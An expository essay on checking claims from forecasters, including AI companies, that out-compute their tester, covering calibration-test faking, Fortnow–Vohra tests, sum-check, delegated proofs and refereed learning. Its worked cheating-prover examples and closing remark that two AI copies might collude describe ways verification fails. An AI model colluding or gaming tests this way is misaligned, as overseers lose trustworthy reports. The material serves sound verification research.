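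Predicting Neptune's position did not require much computing. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where another planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. The planets lie close to a single circle in the sky, so a random guess along that circle would have been that close about once in 180 tries. This one prediction is therefore strong evidence for Le Verrier's data and theory, which he applied with pen and paper.

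For chaotic weather, extra computing power soon stops helping. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, a rough but common estimate, then extending the forecast by two weeks requires measurements about 128 times as accurate. A million times more computing power would let a weather model use a grid about 32 times finer, since halving the spacing takes about 16 times as many steps. But a finer grid wouldn't supply the missing measurements of the air between instruments. An informed forecaster in Sandroni's sense, who knows the probabilities given the public record, may say little more than how often it rains at that time of year. The office has to pass that forecaster, so it would also have to pass anyone who took the same forecasts from an almanac.

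A forecaster can use its computing power to game a test or to predict the events themselves. A forecaster that can factor may pass the factoring test without knowing anything about how nature behaves, but a system that works out a protein's shape from its sequence has found what the tester wanted to know. Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. That advice suits a record of rain forecasts, where the extra complexity could have gone into gaming the test, but it would have been wrong for AlphaFold, which predicted protein shapes that its competitors and judges could not have computed themselves.

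### Planted puzzles and ordinary events

The office could make sure its record contains a hard problem by publishing the product of two secret primes every Monday and revealing the primes later. This test would be as hard to pass as factoring is assumed to be, but it would measure only whether the forecaster can factor, so an excellent meteorologist would fail while a system with a fast factoring algorithm and no weather data would pass.

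Requiring a forecaster to solve a factoring puzzle as well as pass a calibration test on its rain forecasts doesn't solve this. A faker that can factor can solve the puzzle and pass the calibration test by forecast-hedging, since neither task makes the other harder. The puzzle would exclude fakers that can't factor, but it would also exclude the meteorologist. It would make the rain forecasts harder to fake only if solving it required knowledge of the weather.

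Real events sometimes reveal the answer to a hard problem. When Eric Lu factored RSA-260 in September 2026, the factors became public. Anyone who had announced them in August would have proved that they could factor the number or had inside information. But RSA-260 was a planted puzzle, which a company had published decades earlier as a challenge. Most events that reveal such an answer depend on someone who hid it or worked hard to find it.

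An election result depends on what millions of people decide to do, not on a hidden puzzle or a long calculation. Forecasters learn about those decisions mainly by asking some of the voters. A random poll of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many voters. More computing power can help a forecaster combine polls or correct for people who don't answer, but it can't substitute for interviewing more voters. If the race is close, a single yes/no result also shows very little about the forecaster's skill, since a coin toss gets it right half the time. A long series of elections gives more evidence, but it is still an ordinary record of forecasts and outcomes, so Sandroni's theorem applies.

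It is difficult to protect a forecast test with computational hardness. The hardness assumption is most trustworthy for puzzles that people construct, but solving these puzzles has nothing to do with forecasting. The events that people want forecast are mostly hard to predict because nobody has the data, and a faker doesn't need that data if the test lets honest experts be uncertain.

Protein contests come closest to solving this problem, because their hidden answers concern the subject the tester cares about. The weather office could similarly withhold the readings from some of its stations and ask the forecaster to predict them from the published ones. Checking would be easy because the office would already have the answers. More computing power would help the forecaster mainly by improving an honest estimate. But this protection would depend on keeping the readings secret, and a forecaster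 with its own instruments nearby or access to the office's files could get around it.

### Short proofs that a theory is wrong

The tester can also face a hard problem. A powerful forecaster may offer a theory so complicated that the office can't tell whether the outcomes contradict it. To prevent this, Gradwohl and Shmaya (2013), in *Tractable Falsifiability*, propose requiring that a short proof of the contradiction exist whenever an observation contradicts the theory. They add this requirement to Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations.

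They compare falsifying a theory to a court case. A plaintiff who thinks the theory is wrong presents observations x and an argument y, and the court checks them with a program V. A theory is *tractably falsifiable* if there is a V that runs in polynomial time, accepts some argument y of polynomial length whenever x contradicts the theory, and accepts no argument when x is consistent with it. The plaintiff may take any amount of time to find y. These theories form the complexity class coNP, in which every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

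One of their examples is the theory that a person ranks all the options and always picks the highest-ranked one available. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No ranking can explain these choices because they form a cycle, so pointing out the cycle is enough to prove that they contradict the theory. Any set of choices that contradicts the theory contains such a cycle.

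Now suppose the theory allows two rankings, perhaps one for each mood, and each choice only has to be the best option in one of them. With 20 options there are about 3 × 10³⁶ pairs of rankings, and the cluster would take more than nine million years to try them all at one pair per operation. Gradwohl and Shmaya show that deciding whether a set of choices fits two rankings is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in NP. So if NP and coNP are different, as most researchers believe, some sets of choices contradict the theory but give the plaintiff no short proof that they do. This is a worst-case result about ever longer lists of choices, so a particular contradiction among 20 options may still have a short proof.

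Another of their examples looks wrong. The example is the theory that every society of n people contains a group of log n who all know one another, and they describe checking it as NP-complete. But trying every group of that size takes only about n^(log n) steps, and few researchers believe that NP-complete problems can be solved that quickly. The example would work with a larger group, such as half of the society.

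Under the proposal, the office can require any AI company that submits a theory about the weather to provide, before testing starts, a fast program for checking claimed contradictions. Instead of looking for contradictions itself, the office could then invite a rival company with its own cluster to find them, and check whatever the rival submits. The forecaster's advantage in computing power matters much less if a rival with as much computing power has a reason to expose its mistakes.

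Fortnow and Vohra's tests already meet a similar condition, as Gradwohl and Shmaya point out. Because these tests run in polynomial time, the record and a run of the test together form a short proof that the forecaster failed. Requiring short proofs protects the office against a theory whose errors it can't recognise, but it doesn't stop a faker from passing with forecasts that rule out too little. For example, a forecaster who says 50% every day makes a claim that is very easy to check, but almost no short record contradicts it.

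Gradwohl and Shmaya also consider a universe that can produce only objects of limited complexity. A theory then needs short refutations only for observations that could occur. This resembles Chung and colleagues' assumption about nature, but here it can make the tester's work easier. Gradwohl and Shmaya also show that more theories become tractably falsifiable when the court can question the plaintiff instead of just reading a written argument.

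## What interactive proofs show about a weak tester and a strong forecaster

In an interactive proof, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* that a mathematical statement is true. The verifier must finish in polynomial time, but it may ask questions and toss coins. A tester is in a similar position when the forecaster can compute far more than it can, and Fortnow and Vohra based their hardest test on this similarity.

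MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) define an *interactive proof* as a procedure for the verifier with two properties. *Completeness* means that if the statement is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3, however much it computes. The exact figures don't matter, because the verifier can repeat the exchange and follow the majority. In many of these procedures, the verifier always accepts a true statement from an honest prover, so one rejection is enough to expose a false statement. Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, notes that repetition then reduces the error very quickly. If the verifier has a 1/2 chance of accepting a false statement in one exchange, the chance that it accepts in all of twenty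 exchanges is less than one in a million.

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) showed that letting a verifier ask questions adds a great deal to what short written proofs can do. Until 1989, most theorists had believed it would add little. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) extended the method to show that a weak verifier can check exactly the statements that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that can be decided with that much memory. Boston University's *Lecture Notes 22* dates the two results to 13 and 26 December 1989. For example, a powerful prover could convince the office's computer that the player to move can force a win in a long board game, even though that computer could never search the game.

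The surprising half of the theorem is that a verifier can check so much. The other half is fairly easy, because a program can find the best prover's chance of success by working backwards through the tree of possible exchanges. This takes little memory, for the same reason that a faker needs little memory to solve the forecasting game by working backwards.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

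The basic tool is the *sum-check protocol*, which lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of inputs. For example, the polynomial f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ + x₁ equals 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 1), 1 at (1, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), so its sum over these four inputs is 3. All arithmetic here is modulo 101, which means we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 150 becomes 49.

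An honest prover claims that the sum is 3. It then sums over x₂ only, keeping x₁ as a variable x, and sends the result, f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = x + 2x = 3x. The verifier checks that the values of 3x at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and sends it to the prover as a *challenge*. At x = 10, 3x is 30, so the prover now has to show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 30. It sends f(10, x) = 10x + 10. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 10 + 20 = 30 and picks a second random challenge, say 7, where 10x + 10 is 80. No sum is left, so the verifier calculates f(10, 7) = 70 + 10 = 80 itself and accepts because the values match.

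The table compares this with a prover that claims the sum is 4.

| | Honest prover | Prover claiming 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 3 | 4 |
| First message | 3x | 4x |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Value at the challenge 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Second message | 10x + 10 | 20x + 10 |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Value at the challenge 7 | 80 | 49 |
| Verifier's own value of f(10, 7) | 80 | 80 |
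| Result | accept | reject |

The cheating prover can't send 3x, because 0 + 3 isn't 4, so it has to send a different line. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, even modulo 101, and 3x and 4x agree only at 0. After any other challenge, the prover has another false sum to defend. If the challenge is 10, for example, it must defend 40 instead of 30. The prover succeeds only if a challenge falls where its line crosses the correct one, which has probability at most 1/101 in each of the two rounds. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

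Extra computing power doesn't improve these odds. The prover can choose almost any crossing point, but the verifier picks the challenge afterwards. If the prover knew in advance that the challenge would be 10, it could send 88x + 59. This line's values at 0 and 1 are 59 and 46, which add up to 4 modulo 101, and its value at 10 is 30, which is correct. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the exchange, and the verifier would accept.

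This weakness matters in practice because designers often replace the verifier's coin tosses with the output of a hash function, so that the prover can produce the whole exchange alone. Researchers already knew that this could make a verifier accept false statements, but only in protocols designed to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard, widely used protocol.

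For a polynomial with r variables, each raised to at most the power d, the protocol takes r rounds. With a prime q in place of 101, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most r·d/q. If there are 100 variables, d is 10 and q is a 128-bit prime, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. At one operation per term, the cluster from the earlier sections would take four years to add them up, and the office's computer would take four trillion. As the verifier, the office's computer only has to check 100 short polynomials and calculate one value of f, and its chance of accepting a false sum is less than 1 in 10³⁵.

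### From sums to games

A sum of this kind can count the solutions of a logical puzzle. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x·y, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). A list of conditions then becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when all of them hold and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all inputs is the number of solutions. If the sum is zero, the puzzle is unsolvable. Most researchers believe that some unsolvable puzzles have no short written proof that they are unsolvable.

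Lund and colleagues used a different counting problem, counting the ways to pair N people with N jobs that suit them. The verifier breaks a claim about N people into several claims about N − 1 people. To keep the list of claims from growing, it merges them two at a time. It draws a line through the two cases, asks the prover for the polynomial that gives the count along that line, and replaces the two claims with one about a random point on the line. If either claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too.

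Proving claims about games takes one more step. "I have a move such that, whatever you reply, I have a move that wins" alternates between "there is" and "for every". In the Boston University notes, "there is" becomes a sum and "for every" becomes a product. Each product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after 100 of them the prover's messages would be far too long to send. To keep the degree low, the prover and verifier replace every higher power of x with x after each step. This doesn't change any of the values that matter, because x² = x when x is 0 or 1.

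### Weather that spells out a proof

In Fortnow and Vohra's *PSPACE test*, the outcomes spell out a whole exchange between a prover and a verifier. The record starts with a statement x from a PSPACE-hard problem, such as a claim that one player can win a certain game. Then come the prover's first message, the verifier's first challenge, and so on to the end. The test fails the forecaster only if all of the following are true:

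- The verifier would accept the exchange.
- The forecaster gave each of the verifier's challenges a probability of at most 1/√q, where q is the number of possible challenges.
- The probabilities that the forecaster gave to the prover's messages multiply to at most 1/n, where n is the length of x.

The sum-check example fits into seven weeks of weather if each number takes seven days and each straight line takes two numbers. With q = 101, the limit for challenges is about 10%, and the example uses a limit of 5% for the prover's messages. The table shows the probabilities two forecasters give to the honest exchange.

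| Days | What the outcomes encode | Forecaster who always announces 50% | Forecaster who can play the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Claimed sum, 3 | not counted | not counted |
| 8–21 | Prover's message, 3x | 1/16,384 | 1 |
| 22–28 | Challenge, 10 | 1/128 | 1/101 |
| 29–42 | Prover's message, 10x + 10 | 1/16,384 | 1 |
| 43–49 | Challenge, 7 | 1/128 | 1/101 |

Both forecasters correctly treat the challenges as random. The one that always announces 50% fails because it gives the prover's messages a joint probability of about one in 270 million, while the other passes because it gives them a joint probability of 100%.

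To see why an informed forecaster passes whatever nature is, call a challenge *bad* if it rescues a cheating prover, as 0 would have done for the message 4x. Each round has at most d bad challenges, and the messages before it determine which they are. The test can fail someone over an exchange with a bad challenge only if the forecaster gave that challenge a probability of at most 1/√q. For an informed forecaster this is the true probability, so over r rounds the risk is at most r·d/√q. If no challenge is bad, the verifier rejects every false statement, and for a true statement it accepts only one set of messages. If an informed forecaster gives those messages a probability of at most 1/n, they occur with probability at most 1/n. The total risk of failing is therefore at most

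r·d/√q + 1/n.

With 100 rounds, d = 10 and a 128-bit prime, the first term is less than 10⁻¹⁶, so the total is about 0.1% for a 1,000-bit statement. The bound is about 25% in the seven-week example because the prime used there, 101, is far too small.

The limit on the challenges' probabilities protects honest experts. Suppose nature always uses the challenges 10 and 7. For the claimed sum of 3, the verifier would accept 101 pairs of messages, only one of which is honest. If nature chose among these pairs at random, an informed forecaster would give each a probability of about 1%, and would fail every time if the test used only the messages. But the informed forecaster also gave each of the two challenges a probability of 100%, which is above the limit, so it passes the test. An interactive proof doesn't need this limit, because the verifier tosses its own coins to choose the challenges. The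 office can't choose the weather at random, so the test uses the forecaster's stated probabilities to determine whether a challenge was unpredictable.

### Why a faker has to be able to play the prover

Suppose nature behaves like an honest prover facing truly random challenges. A faker could avoid failing by giving the actual challenge a probability above 1/√q. But its probabilities add up to 1, so it can do this for fewer than √q of the q possible challenges. The chance that a random challenge is one of these is below 1/√q, which is less than 1 in 10¹⁹ when q is a 128-bit prime. To pass reliably, the faker must therefore give the prover's messages a joint probability above 1/n.

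Someone who wants to know whether x is true can use such a faker in place of the prover. They give the faker x as if x were weather, draw each bit of the prover's messages from its forecasts, choose the challenges at random and apply the verifier's check at the end. If x is true, the check succeeds about once in n tries. With n = 1,000, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 tries succeeds. If x is false, the check almost never succeeds, because the interactive proof is sound against every prover, including the faker. A fast faker would therefore give a fast, randomised method for solving every problem in PSPACE.

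The factoring test relies on the same form of argument, but its final check is a multiplication that anyone can do. No such check is known for a PSPACE-hard statement, so this test uses an interactive proof instead. This lets Fortnow and Vohra extend the argument from factoring to a much larger class of problems, and this test, unlike the factoring test, would still work if someone found a fast factoring algorithm.

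### Sound against whom?

An interactive proof protects a weak verifier even from a prover of unlimited power, but a test built on one does not give a weak tester the same protection against a forecaster. In Fortnow and Vohra's argument, the soundness of the proof guarantees only that a faker can't pass without enough computing power to produce the prover's messages. A forecaster with that much power passes the test while knowing nothing about nature.

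Fortnow and Vohra don't spell out how the faker would do so, but the rules of the test suggest a simple method. Once x appears in the record, the faker calculates the honest prover's messages and gives each a probability of 100%. Before each challenge, it calculates the bad values and gives each a probability slightly above 1/√q. There are at most d bad values, so they use up very little probability, and the faker spreads the rest evenly. For example, if the record contained a claimed sum of 4 followed by 4x, the faker would give the challenge 0 a probability of 10%.

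If a bad challenge then comes up, the test can't fail the faker, because the faker gave that challenge a high enough probability. If none comes up, the verifier accepts only when the statement is true and the messages are the honest ones, and the faker gave those messages a probability of 100%. So the faker passes on every possible record without randomising, and it never has to consider how likely nature is to produce any of them.

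Goldreich distinguishes ordinary soundness, which holds however much effort a cheating prover makes, from *computational soundness*, which holds only if the prover's effort stays within presumed limits. Systems with the weaker guarantee are called *arguments*. Chung and colleagues, who studied forecast tests when nature runs in polynomial time, took the terms "complete" and "sound" from interactive proofs. In these terms, the PSPACE test is computationally sound at best. In the published version of their paper, Fortnow and Vohra suitably limit their claim to "a computationally efficient forecaster".

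By Sandroni's theorem, no finite test that passes the truth can have ordinary soundness. The theorem's proof combines the faker's winning replies to each of nature's strategies. The theorem has no counterpart for interactive proofs, because a prover with a false statement has no winning replies to the verifier's random challenges.

Even the weaker guarantee depends on an unproved assumption. Goldreich shows that an argument which stops every feasible cheating prover, but not every cheating prover, can exist only if some problems in PSPACE have no fast algorithm, because a best possible prover needs only polynomial memory. The same is true of finite, polynomial-time forecast tests that pass the truth, since polynomial memory is enough to fake those too. The PSPACE test relies on one of the safest hardness assumptions available, because a fast algorithm for PSPACE would also give fast algorithms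 for factoring and every other problem in NP.

### How much the stronger assumption is worth

If adding up every term were the only way to act as the prover, each extra variable would double the prover's work. Twenty more variables would offset a million-fold advantage in computing power and add only twenty rounds for the verifier. With factoring, the length of the number would have to increase by much more to have the same effect. In practice, extra variables add less work than this, because there are faster ways to count the solutions of many kinds of puzzle. PSPACE-hardness also concerns the hardest cases, so a designer would still have to find examples that are hard for the particular forecaster.

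The record would be long. In the example with 100 variables, each of the 100 rounds contains eleven coefficients and one challenge, at 128 bits each. That makes 153,600 outcomes, or about 420 years of daily weather, compared with 11 years for a 2,048-bit factoring test.

Producing the outcomes is a bigger obstacle. Planting a factoring problem only takes choosing two primes and multiplying them, but planting a PSPACE-hard problem with its proof generally means doing the prover's work. Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that their proofs need nature to be capable of complicated behaviour, and here nature has to be about as powerful as the best prover. The office can't generate such a record on its own computer. It could hire a company with its own cluster to write one, but a forecaster with a similar cluster could then calculate the same messages.

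As in the factoring test, an honest expert who understands nature perfectly but can't do the calculation fails along with the weak fakers. So if a faker has more computing power than any honest expert, the test passes the faker and fails the experts.

### What a weak tester can still use

In the sum-check protocol, only the verifier's future coin tosses are secret. Its messages are random numbers, and a prover gains nothing by knowing every detail of the procedure. The office could likewise publish its rules, collect forecasts for 500 towns, and only then draw ten towns at random to check. The forecaster would have to prepare every forecast as if it might be checked, while the office would do a fiftieth of the work of checking them all. But drawing towns at random doesn't restore soundness, because Sandroni's theorem also applies to tests drawn at random with known odds.

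Quick checking is useful whenever the office has a mathematical question. Shamir's prover can take exponential time even for a quick calculation, which would make it useless for everyday work. Goldreich surveys *doubly efficient* proofs, in which an honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the problem. One of them proves that a network contains no group of a given size whose members all know one another. With 1,000 people and groups of five, the prover does roughly as much work as going through 10¹⁵ lists of five people, which would take the office's computer over a day at one step per list. The verifier's work is closer to reading the list of acquaintances ten times. The proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so the office could accept the result from a forecaster it distrusts.

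The same approach can check a program without a trusted program to compare it with. In Lund and colleagues' protocol, the verifier's questions are all counting problems of the same type as the original, so a program meant to solve these problems can serve as the prover for its own answers. If an answer is wrong, the verifier will almost certainly detect the error from the program's replies to the follow-up questions.

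Interactive proofs don't show whether the forecasts match the weather, which is what the office most wants to know. Suppose the forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain and proves that a certain program, given certain measurements, produces 70%. The office then knows that the calculation is correct, but most such days might still be dry because the program describes the atmosphere badly. The forecaster can also be required to prove claims about its data or learned models, but someone must first state each claim precisely.

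The office has no equivalent of the last step of the sum-check protocol, in which the verifier calculates the polynomial's value at the final random point. In an example from MIT's notes, a cheating prover passes the check in every round, and the verifier catches it only at this last step. The verifier can do the calculation because it has the polynomial, but the office has no formula for nature's probabilities that it could evaluate at a point of its choice. It can compare a 70% forecast only with one wet or dry day.

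## Asking the forecaster to prove its claims

A forecaster with far more computing power than the weather office can still prove some claims to it. What it can prove depends on what the office can supply: outcomes the forecaster hasn't seen, a rival forecaster, or people who can judge an argument.

| What the forecaster can prove | What the office needs | Is the proof sound against unlimited computing power? |
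|---|---|---|
| A certain program and data produced this forecast | The data, and the program or a fingerprint of it | Yes for interactive proofs, no for the shorter cryptographic ones |
| The outcomes don't follow a given almanac | Independent outcomes that the forecaster hasn't seen | Yes |
| A prediction rule is close to the best of its kind | Independent outcomes, sometimes far fewer than it takes to find the rule | Yes |
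| One model makes fewer errors than another | An honest rival, and one measurement of the office's choice | Yes, if the rival really is honest and can do its part |
| An argument is correct | A rival with similar computing power, and human judgement | Only if the forecaster writes out the whole argument |

### Proving that a program ran correctly

*Delegated computation* lets a weak computer check a long calculation by a stronger one. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published one method, a doubly efficient proof, in 2008, and Jin (2024) presents it in lecture slides.

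The protocol arranges the calculation in layers, each using only the results of the layer below. The forecaster states the final result. The sum-check protocol then turns this claim into one about a random point in the layer below, and so on down to the input. The office has the input, so it can check the last claim itself.

The office's work depends mainly on the number of layers, not on the total number of operations. Chips that take a billion consecutive steps a second get through at most 3.6 × 10¹² layers in an hour. If checking took 100 operations per layer, which is optimistic, the office's computer could check the cluster's hour of work in ten hours, whereas repeating that work would take it 114 million years.

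Cryptographic proofs can be much shorter. The forecaster writes out a long proof, publishes a hash of it, and reveals only the few places the office picks at random. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) traces this approach to Kilian and Micali and points out that it protects only against polynomial-time cheating. A forecaster who could find two texts with the same hash could change the proof after seeing the office's questions. With a 256-bit hash, finding two such texts by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ tries, or a billion years on the cluster, but a better algorithm might be faster.

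Researchers have built such proofs for neural networks that classify photographs, and ordinary computers can check them. The proofs can keep the network secret. A company could publish a fingerprint of its network's weights and prove every evening that its forecast came from those weights. This would assure the office that the company hadn't quietly switched models.

A proof that training ran as promised doesn't show that the model is good. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) discusses a client who pays a company to train a model on the company's own data. Such a proof can't reveal that the data were skewed, and training can produce a poor model even when the data are good and every step runs correctly.

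A faker could also prove that it ran its program correctly. The forecast-hedging method is a short program whose input is the public record, so the proof would be easy to produce. If the company kept its program secret, the office couldn't tell this proof from one about a real weather model.

### Proving that the almanac is wrong

To learn about the weather itself, the office has to use real outcomes. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) introduced proofs about an unknown probability distribution. The verifier can draw independent samples from it, while the prover knows the whole distribution but can't be trusted.

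In one example, the prover claims that no two neighbouring numbers ever occur, so that if 7 is possible, 6 and 8 are not. The verifier draws a few samples, secretly adds 1 to about half of them, and asks the prover for the originals. If the claim is true, the prover can always tell which numbers the verifier changed, but if neighbouring numbers occur often enough, it has to guess. The verifier needs the same number of samples however many numbers are possible, while a tester without a prover needs about √n samples for n possible numbers.

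Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, give a protocol closer to what the weather office needs. Suppose an almanac treats rain in two towns as separate tosses of a fair coin, and the forecaster claims that the towns usually have the same weather. One round works as follows:

1. The office tosses a coin in secret.
2. On heads, it picks a real day at random from records that it hasn't published. On tails, it makes up a day according to the almanac.
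3. It sends the forecaster the two towns' weather for that day, without the date.
4. The forecaster guesses whether the day is real.

| Weather | Real probability | Almanac's probability | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wet | 45% | 25% | real |
| Both dry | 45% | 25% | real |
| Only the first wet | 5% | 25% | made up |
| Only the second wet | 5% | 25% | made up |

A forecaster who follows the last column is right on 90% of the real days and 50% of the made-up ones, or 70% overall. To see that nobody can do better, let S be the patterns that a forecaster calls real. If p(S) is their real probability and a(S) is the almanac's, the forecaster is right with probability

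½ · p(S) + ½ · (1 − a(S)) = ½ · (1 + p(S) − a(S)).

The largest possible value of p(S) − a(S) is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is 0.4 here. If the almanac is right, the distance is zero and every forecaster guesses the coin toss correctly half the time. More computing power doesn't help, because the pattern is the only clue to the toss.

With 20 towns, there are about a million possible patterns. Suppose the office wants to know whether the distance is at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. A forecaster who knows the real probabilities is right at least 90% of the time in the first case, and nobody can be right more than 60% of the time in the second. If the office plays 100 rounds and requires 75 correct guesses, the chance of a wrong conclusion is below 1% in either case. This uses about 50 real days. Canonne and colleagues note that testing without a forecaster's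 help takes about k/log k samples for k patterns, which here means tens of thousands.

Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply to this protocol because the protocol doesn't reliably pass a forecaster who knows the truth. If the real weather matches the almanac, an expert who knows this still guesses right only half the time. The office can therefore use the protocol to confirm that a forecaster knows something the almanac leaves out, but it can't treat failure as a sign of ignorance.

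Chiesa and Gur show that proving the almanac is *right* takes many more samples. If the almanac is right, the office already knows everything an honest forecaster knows, so it can work out the forecaster's answers itself. Any protocol for proving the almanac right would therefore also work without the forecaster. An office working alone needs about √k samples to test whether all k patterns are equally likely, which is about 1,000 for 20 towns and 34 million for 50 towns.

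The same number of samples is enough to check any full list of probabilities that the forecaster writes down. So a forecaster can prove with few samples that the almanac's probabilities are wrong, but it needs many more to prove that its own are right.

The coin toss has to stay secret, since a forecaster who saw it would always guess correctly. Chiesa and Gur prove that if the verifier reveals its coin tosses as it makes them, the number of samples multiplied by the length of the conversation can't fall much below the number of samples needed without a prover. Written proofs have the same limit. If the coin tosses are secret, the number of samples and the length of the conversation can both be small.

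Other proofs could help an honest forecaster whose forecasts are vague. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a distribution is. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) explains that estimating the entropy of a distribution over N values takes roughly N samples, but that Herman and Rothblum found a proof that a verifier can check with roughly √N. For a million patterns, the verifier would need thousands of samples instead of hundreds of thousands or more. A forecaster could use this proof to show that the patterns are hard to predict and that no rival could do much better without extra information. In later work, *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, Herman and Rothblum study proofs that an honest prover can produce in polynomial time.

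### When there is only one history

All these proofs need independent samples from the same distribution. A hospital can get them by picking patients at random from a large population, and a factory by picking parts from a production line. The weather office can pick unpublished days at random from an old archive. The forecaster might then prove a claim about the archived days, but applying it to next year requires the separate assumption that next year's weather will resemble them.

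An election happens only once, and so do the next three years of weather. A three-year daily record of whether it rained in one town is a single sample from a distribution over 2¹⁰⁹⁵ possible histories. Testing a full list of probabilities for those histories would take about √(2¹⁰⁹⁵) samples, a number with 165 digits.

Neighbouring days usually have similar weather, so the office would overestimate its evidence if it treated each day as a separate sample. If the weather changed only once every ten days, for example, a record of 1,000 days would contain only 100 independent observations. A cheating forecaster could exploit this error without any unusual computing power.

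Keeping the real sample secret is also harder when there is only one history. The guessing protocol needs only one real sample per round, but the forecaster must not recognise it. Anyone can look up last year's rain in a large town, so the office would have to use records from private stations.

### Proving that a prediction rule is good

Many AI forecasters learn a rule from past cases and apply it to new ones. If the new cases are independent, the office can measure the rule's error rate without a proof. About 4,600 random cases are enough to estimate that rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the rule is.

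It is harder to tell whether that error rate is good. A rule that is wrong 15% of the time could be the best available or a very poor one. Goldwasser and colleagues study proofs that a rule is close to the best in some class. Their key tool is a *certificate of loss*, which shows that every rule in the class makes at least a certain number of errors.

Some rules forecast rain whenever humidity is above a cut-off. To show that every such rule is wrong on at least 15% of days, the forecaster points out that 15% of all days are wet with humidity below 60%, and another 15% are dry with humidity of at least 60%. A cut-off of 60% or higher gets every day in the first group wrong, and a lower cut-off gets every day in the second wrong. The office only has to check the sizes of the two groups, which takes a fixed number of random days for a given accuracy.

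Suppose there are d separate cut-offs, such as one for each of 10,000 towns. Learning good cut-offs takes at least about d random cases. With the forecaster's certificates, the office needs only roughly √d cases to check that the error rate is at most about twice the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 cases instead of 10,000. The office needs fewer cases because it checks all the claimed group sizes together as one distribution, instead of one at a time.

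The proof holds against a forecaster with unlimited computing power, and an honest forecaster needs only polynomial time. But the saving in samples depends on the class of rules. Goldwasser and colleagues construct another class for which checking takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. A later paper, *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, extends the saving to more classes of yes/no functions.

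Goldwasser and colleagues also let the verifier use measurements that only the prover can make. The verifier mixes in questions whose answers it already knows. In a simplified version, the office asks for 100 readings and secretly knows ten of them. A forecaster who falsifies 20 readings escapes detection about 10% of the time. The office can't use this method on future weather, because nobody knows the answers yet.

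Even a valid proof covers only the class of rules the office chose. A humidity cut-off could be the best possible cut-off and still be much worse than an ordinary weather model.

### Two forecasters who check each other

An office that can find a second powerful forecaster may need very few measurements. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a weak learner choosing between two models with help from two provers. At least one prover is honest, but the learner doesn't know which.

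One of their examples is a laboratory choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Each real test is expensive because the laboratory has to make the proteins and image them. Suppose there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible cases. The laboratory only needs to look at cases where the models disagree, but if there are only 300 of these, picking cases at random will find one about once in 3,500 tries.

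The protocol first finds the number of disagreements. Company A says there are 300, with 180 in the first half of the list and 120 in the second. If the true total is different, at least one of these counts is wrong. Company B points to a half with a wrong count, A divides that half again, and they repeat this until one case is left after 20 rounds. The laboratory runs both models on that case to see whether A was lying. The companies then swap roles.

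The laboratory can use the same counting method to pick disagreements fairly. It chooses a random number from 1 to 300, say 217, and asks for the 217th disagreement on the list. It then counts the disagreements before that case to check that the companies have given it the right one.

The laboratory asks both companies for the true result in each of the randomly sampled disagreements. If the companies report the same results, it accepts them, since at least one company is honest. If their reports differ, it picks one disputed case and runs that experiment itself. This shows which company lied, so the laboratory can use the other company's results for the whole sample. It therefore needs at most one experiment to choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. For ε = 10%, the sample has to contain on the order of 100 disagreements.

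The laboratory must be able to choose which case to test. Canetti and colleagues prove that a learner who only gets random labelled cases needs at least about 1/η of them to reduce its extra error to η, even with two provers. For an extra error of 0.01%, that means at least about 10,000 cases. A weather office can choose which of its private stations to check, but it has to wait until next March to observe that month's weather. It also can't measure the true chance of rain on a particular day, so the protocol can compare predictions of outcomes but can't directly verify a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

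An honest company may need a lot of computing power to prove its claims, even though unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest one. In general, the honest company's work grows exponentially with the number of bits that describe a case. Canetti and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable for arbitrary models if certain standard problems are as hard as researchers believe. If each model depends on only a few known bits, the honest company can work quickly.

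The assumption that one company is honest matters more than any of these drawbacks. Two copies of the same AI system might give the same false answer, and the laboratory would then have no dispute to settle. Canetti and colleagues suggest that rewards for exposing a rival's errors could replace the assumption of honesty. A related protocol for checking ordinary computations is already used commercially with competing providers. But this works only if the providers gain more by exposing each other than by colluding.

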